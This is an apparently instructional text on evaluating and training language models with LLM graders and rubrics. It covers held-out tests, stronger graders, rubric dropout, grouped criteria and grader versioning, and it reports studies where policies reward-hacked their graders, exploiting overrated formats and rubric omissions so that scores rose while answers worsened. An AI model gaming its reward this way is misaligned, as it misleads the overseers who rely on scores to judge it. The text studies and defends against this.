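|---|---|---|---|
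| Same grader, same prompts | None | Training that fails to raise the score | Memorised answers, errors by the grader, missing criteria |
| Same grader, new prompts | Test items that training never uses | Memorised answers | Bad answers that the grader passes on any prompt |
| Same rubric, stronger grader | A more expensive model, for test answers only | Criteria that the training grader wrongly marks as met | Faults the rubric leaves out, errors both graders make |
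| Different criteria | Expert time to write them | Faults the training rubric leaves out or underweights | Errors by the grader, if it is the same one |
| Human review of a sample | Reviewers' time after every training run | Errors that all the graders share | Rare faults, faults the reviewers can't see |

Suppose the shop trains its support assistant on questions about kettles, toasters and lamps, which customers can return within 30 days. A test on the same questions shows whether training raised the score, but the assistant may have learned to write "30 days" for every product. New questions about a mattress with a 100-day trial would reveal this. The shop has to keep its test questions out of training, so if it has 500 labelled questions and holds back 100, it can train on only 400.

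Testing on new questions doesn't help when the grader is at fault. Su's policy learned a format that GPT-4o overrated, and the format raised its scores just as much on questions it had never seen. A stronger grader using the same rubric can catch such errors if it doesn't share them, but it will still miss whatever the rubric omits. This is why Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rated the trained policy higher with the rubric and the untrained model higher without it.

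Testing on different criteria can reveal an omission even if the same model applies both sets. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied both HealthBench's case-specific criteria and the physicians' separate criteria. Scores rose on the first set and fell on the second, so the criteria caused the difference. The choice of grader still affected the size of the loss on the physicians' criteria, which was smaller with a grader from the same family as the training grader.

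Human review can find errors that every automatic grader misses, but a small sample can easily miss rare ones. If reviewers read 100 randomly chosen replies and find nothing wrong, up to about 3% of the assistant's replies could still be bad, at the usual 95% confidence. With 300 clean replies, the limit is about 1%. At three minutes each, 100 replies take five hours to review, but 100 comparisons like those in GDPval would take over 100 hours. Reviewers also need the tool log, because they can't tell from the conversation alone that an identity check never happened.

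### A cheap grader for training and an expensive one for testing

Yang and colleagues combined several of these separations in their medical run, where the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. The training rubrics had about 30 criteria each. The 1,000 test prompts didn't overlap with the training prompts, and physicians wrote separate rubrics for them. Claude, which costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, graded only the test answers, every 20 steps, and its scores were never used in training.

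After the peak, Claude's score averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, and the gap between the two graders' scores grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

GPT-4o-mini's 72% came from new prompts and rubrics. A team that had changed both but kept the grader would have seen steady improvement. At step 600, GPT-4o-mini marked 87.7% of the test criteria as met, while Claude marked 48.7%. Almost all the disagreement was over criteria that only GPT-4o-mini marked as met, and Claude alone marked just 2.5% of all criteria as met.

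Claude, the more expensive grader, was affordable because it graded only the test answers. Judging from the length of the runs, each training step used about 64 prompts with 16 answers each, so 20 steps produce about 20,000 training answers but 1,000 test answers. A grader that costs 20 times as much per answer and grades a twentieth as many answers roughly doubles the total cost of grading. Using Claude for every reward would have multiplied the cost of grading the training answers by 20.

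A team could use Claude's scores to choose a checkpoint, and would keep the one from around step 240. That checkpoint's score would be slightly too high, because picking the best of 30 noisy scores favours one that is high by chance. The team would need fresh prompts or a human review to measure the chosen checkpoint.

The timing of the peak also depends on what the test measures. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, scores on the physicians' separate criteria fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. That study used a smaller model and a different training grader, so Yang and colleagues' policy may not have followed the same pattern. But most HealthBench criteria are case-specific, and scores on a test built mainly on them could keep rising after the policy had become worse at the main decision.

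### Leaving out part of the rubric

Yang and colleagues also tried to delay the decline with a method they call rubric dropout. At each training step, the program leaves out a new random part of each prompt's rubric, always keeping at least three criteria, and calculates the reward from the rest. A trick that satisfies only one criterion therefore earns nothing when that criterion is left out. Testing always uses the full rubric. The method needs no extra calls to the grader, which judges every criterion anyway.

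All replies to a prompt must be scored on the same criteria. In the kettle rubric, a polite reply that gives only the right time limit earns 4 points for the limit and 1 for tone. If the program leaves out the time-limit criterion, the reply scores 1/6, or 0.17. If it leaves out the criterion for explaining how to start a return, the reply scores 5/7, or 0.71. If the criteria differed between replies, GRPO could reward one of two identical replies and penalise the other.

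The researchers offer some mathematics as intuition for why this might work. Let δₖ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k (1 or 0) and the group's average verdict. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the answer's lead over the group is

u = Σ wₖδₖ.

If the program leaves out each criterion with probability f, the lead has

mean (1 − f)u and variance f(1 − f) Σ wₖ²δₖ².

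Suppose two answers each lead by 4 points, the first on a single criterion and the second on four criteria worth 1 point each. With f at 0.5, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Training therefore gets a less reliable signal from an answer whose lead comes from one criterion, as it might for an answer that uses a trick.

The table shows Claude's average score on the test prompts between steps 400 and 600.

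| Subject and policy size | Full rubric | About 30% left out | About 50% left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The method didn't always help. Leaving out half the criteria made no difference to the smallest medical policy, and leaving out 60% lowered the 8B medical policy's score to 27.7. The 4B medical policy scored 26.2 with half the criteria left out, but when the researchers repeated the run it scored 23.1, about the same as with the full rubric. If two identical runs can differ by three points, none of the medical gains is reliable. The gains of six to seven points in science are more convincing, although each comes from a single run.

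Rubric dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the 8B policy's score peaked near step 200, then fell by 21.5 points with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with half of it left out. Peak scores without and with dropout were close, at 67.5 and 69.8 in science and 31.2 and 31.5 in medicine. A team that tests regularly and keeps the best checkpoint would therefore get most of the benefit without dropout.

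Some rubrics repeat the same requirement in different words. If three criteria are near-copies, leaving out each with a probability of 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tried grouping similar criteria and leaving out whole groups, which raised Claude's scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from comparing the 4B medical run with the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. Averaging each method over its two runs reduces the gain to about 0.9.

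Random omission doesn't suit a requirement that must always hold. If the program left out one of the four kettle criteria at random at each step, the right time limit would earn no credit in a quarter of the steps. Yang and colleagues suggest exempting essential criteria, but they didn't test this.

### Changing how criteria count

Rubric dropout still adds up points for separate criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scores criteria in groups. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task, such as ruling out an emergency, choosing tests and deciding where to send the patient. It rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a failure clause, for example that the answer must not delay urgent care. The grader gives credit for a group only if the answer meets the whole requirement without violating the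 failure clause. The paper calls the rewritten groups protocol-level rubrics.

The table shows what happened to Qwen3-4B in medicine, averaged over three runs of each training method.

| Reward | Physicians' separate criteria | Case-specific criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the maximum answer length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
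| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Limiting the length made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved them on the physicians' criteria. A stronger penalty on KL divergence helped, but only by stopping the policy from learning much. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall score worked as well as the protocol-level rubric in medicine and required no rewriting. In science, the protocol-level rubric recovered 7.5 points of the loss, while methods that kept the original criteria separate or merely combined them recovered at most 3.2.

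The model scored 66.3 on the physicians' criteria when fine-tuned to imitate example answers to the same medical prompts, higher than with any of these rewards. But the 8B models trained this way lost 12 points on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. A team that already has good example answers should still try imitation before reinforcement learning.

Grouping also doesn't guarantee that the most important criterion decides the result. Suppose the shop puts the time limit and the explanation of how to start a return in one group, worth 7 points, and the order number and tone in another, worth 3. The reply that gives the limit as 60 days now scores 0.3 instead of 0.6. But the polite reply that gives only the right limit completes neither group, so its score falls from 0.5 to 0. It still scores lower than the reply with the wrong limit, so the shop needs a gate on the time limit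 as well.

Other methods rewrite the rubric during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* (2025) compares answers from the current policy with answers from a reference model and turns the differences into new criteria. *DR Tulu* (2025) updates its rubrics as a research agent finds new information and new ways of answering. Rewriting the rubric can close a loophole the policy has already found. But training scores from before and after a rewrite aren't comparable, so the team needs a fixed rubric for testing.

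*A Unified Training Lifecycle for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lyngkhoi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentTune, an open toolkit for training agents. It has defences that act on the grader instead of the rubric. It can pick a grading prompt at random for each call, so that a policy can't adapt to one fixed wording. It can also have the grader rank several attempts together, and can limit the score of an agent that searches too much. Another rule caps the grader's score at 0.2 if the answer shares no vocabulary with the documents the agent retrieved.

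The paper's main experiments don't test these defences, and each has limits. Changing the prompt leaves the grader itself the same, so the model being trained can still exploit any error that survives rewording. If every answer in a group gets a different prompt, some of the differences in reward will come from the prompts. The cap would catch an answer that ignored its sources completely, but it would probably miss the reply that gives 60 days instead of 30, because that reply shares almost all its words with the refund policy.

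### Graders age

A grader that worked well last year may do worse on answers from newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, tested this with difficult mathematics problems. They collected answers from an older group of models, which solved about 25% of the problems, and a newer group, which solved about 45%. They then fine-tuned three language models as graders on answers from one group or the other, using three training methods.

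Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. A grader earned credit only if it chose the right answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score 25%. The table shows the results for the largest grader, Mistral-24B, trained with the method that gave it the highest scores.

| Answers used to train the grader | Accuracy on older models' answers | Accuracy on newer models' answers |
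|---|---|---|
| Older models' | 71.4% | 65.2% |
| Newer models' | 68.5% | 71.1% |

All nine graders trained on the older answers did worse on the newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Retraining on the newer answers raised every grader's accuracy on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. It had less effect on the older answers, where the retrained graders scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than the originals.

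Out-of-date training data explains only part of the decline, because the same three models were also 2.7 to 4.7 points less accurate on the newer answers before any fine-tuning. Wrong answers from stronger models may be harder to recognise, which would fit Li's finding that fixed graders passed more failed repairs from more capable coding agents. If so, a prompted grader can become less accurate as the models it grades improve, even though nobody trained it on old answers.

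The graders were also less accurate on problems they hadn't seen in training. The retrained Mistral-24B scored 81.3% on new answers to familiar problems and 71.1% on answers to new problems. A team that fine-tunes a grader should therefore check it on new questions as well as new answers. These models are all old and the results cover only mathematics, so the size of the effect will differ for other models and subjects.

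Providers also retire the models that developers use as graders. OpenAI's guide lists nine models that can serve as graders, but the company scheduled four of them (GPT-4.1 nano, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini) for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and o3 for 11 December. The guide's sample grader uses o4-mini, so a developer who copied it would have had to replace the model within months of the April announcement.

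The replacement may not last long either. OpenAI recommended replacing fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.4 nano, but has since scheduled GPT-5.4 nano for shutdown on 1 April 2027. It normally gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and as little as two weeks for previews. A team that needs the same grader for years can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, although the copy will still become outdated.

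### Versions, old outputs and new labels

Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same grader. The team should give each grader a version number and record the exact model release, the prompt, the rubric, the settings and the code that reads the reply. A change to any of these makes a new version. A general model name isn't enough, because the provider may point it to a newer release.

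The team should also save the application's outputs with their scores, so that a new grader can score the old outputs. Suppose the shop's assistant scored 0.78 in spring with the old grader, and a new version scores 0.84 in autumn with a new grader. Before the old grader shuts down, the shop runs both graders on both sets of replies.

| Replies | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Spring assistant | 0.78 | 0.83 |
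| Autumn assistant | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The improvement was one point with either grader. The other five points of the apparent gain came from changing graders. If the old grader had no longer been available, the shop could still have compared the two assistants using the right-hand column, but only because it had saved the spring replies.

Re-scoring gives a fair comparison only if the new grader is equally strict with both assistants. It may be more lenient towards the autumn assistant, especially if training has changed how that assistant writes. The shop can check this only with human labels for both sets of replies.

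After each training run, people should label a new random sample of the assistant's replies, because the grader's old error rates may no longer hold. Mixing in some replies from before training, without telling the reviewers which are which, shows whether the reviewers' standards have changed. The shop can then add the new labels to its calibration set, noting which assistant wrote each reply.

The shop should also review some of the highest-scoring replies to look for new tricks. It shouldn't count them in the estimate of the pass rate, because they aren't a random sample.

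### When plain reuse is enough

Using one grader for both training and testing is reasonable when it checks everything that matters. The help desk can use exact label matches for both if the training and test tickets are different and the reference labels are correct. A second grader would usually either agree with the string comparison or be wrong. The same applies to a database check that compares every relevant record with the expected result.

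Even exact checks need to be tested. Lyngkhoi and colleagues acknowledge that one of AgentTune's default reward settings gives the same score to a correct tool call, a malformed one and a missing one. A team that used this setting for both training and testing would learn nothing from either. Running the grader on a few deliberately broken outputs would reveal the fault in minutes.

Reuse is also fairly safe after light tuning, such as choosing between three prompts that a developer wrote, because the developer hasn't searched for wording that exploits the grader. One of the prompts could still happen to suit the grader, and choosing the highest score slightly inflates the result. If all three prompts would pass 80% of replies in the long run, the highest score in a test of 200 replies is about two percentage points too high on average, assuming the errors in the three scores are independent.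 Testing the chosen prompt on new items removes this inflation.

Even a short reinforcement learning run can optimize heavily against its grader. The scores from Yang and colleagues' two graders rose together for about 240 steps, but the medical policy in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had lost more than a third of its score on the physicians' criteria after only 50 steps. A team can't choose a safe number of steps in advance, so it has to test early and often with something other than the training grader.

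Regression tests are another good use for a shared grader. They look for items that used to pass and now fail, and each new failure gives a developer something specific to inspect. Training pushes the grader's score up, so a drop is worth investigating. A rise may be false, so the test won't show that the application has improved, and it can also miss a bad reply that the grader has always accepted.

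Reusing the same grader is hardest to justify when a model grader supplies the reward over a long training run and its score is then used to decide whether to release the trained model. The refund agent's state check and policy gate can be used in both training and testing, with separate cases for each. Developers should keep charting the score from the grounding grader used in training, but not use it for the release decision. For that, the shop should use a stronger grounding grader that reads the tool log, along with a human review of the trained agent's replies.
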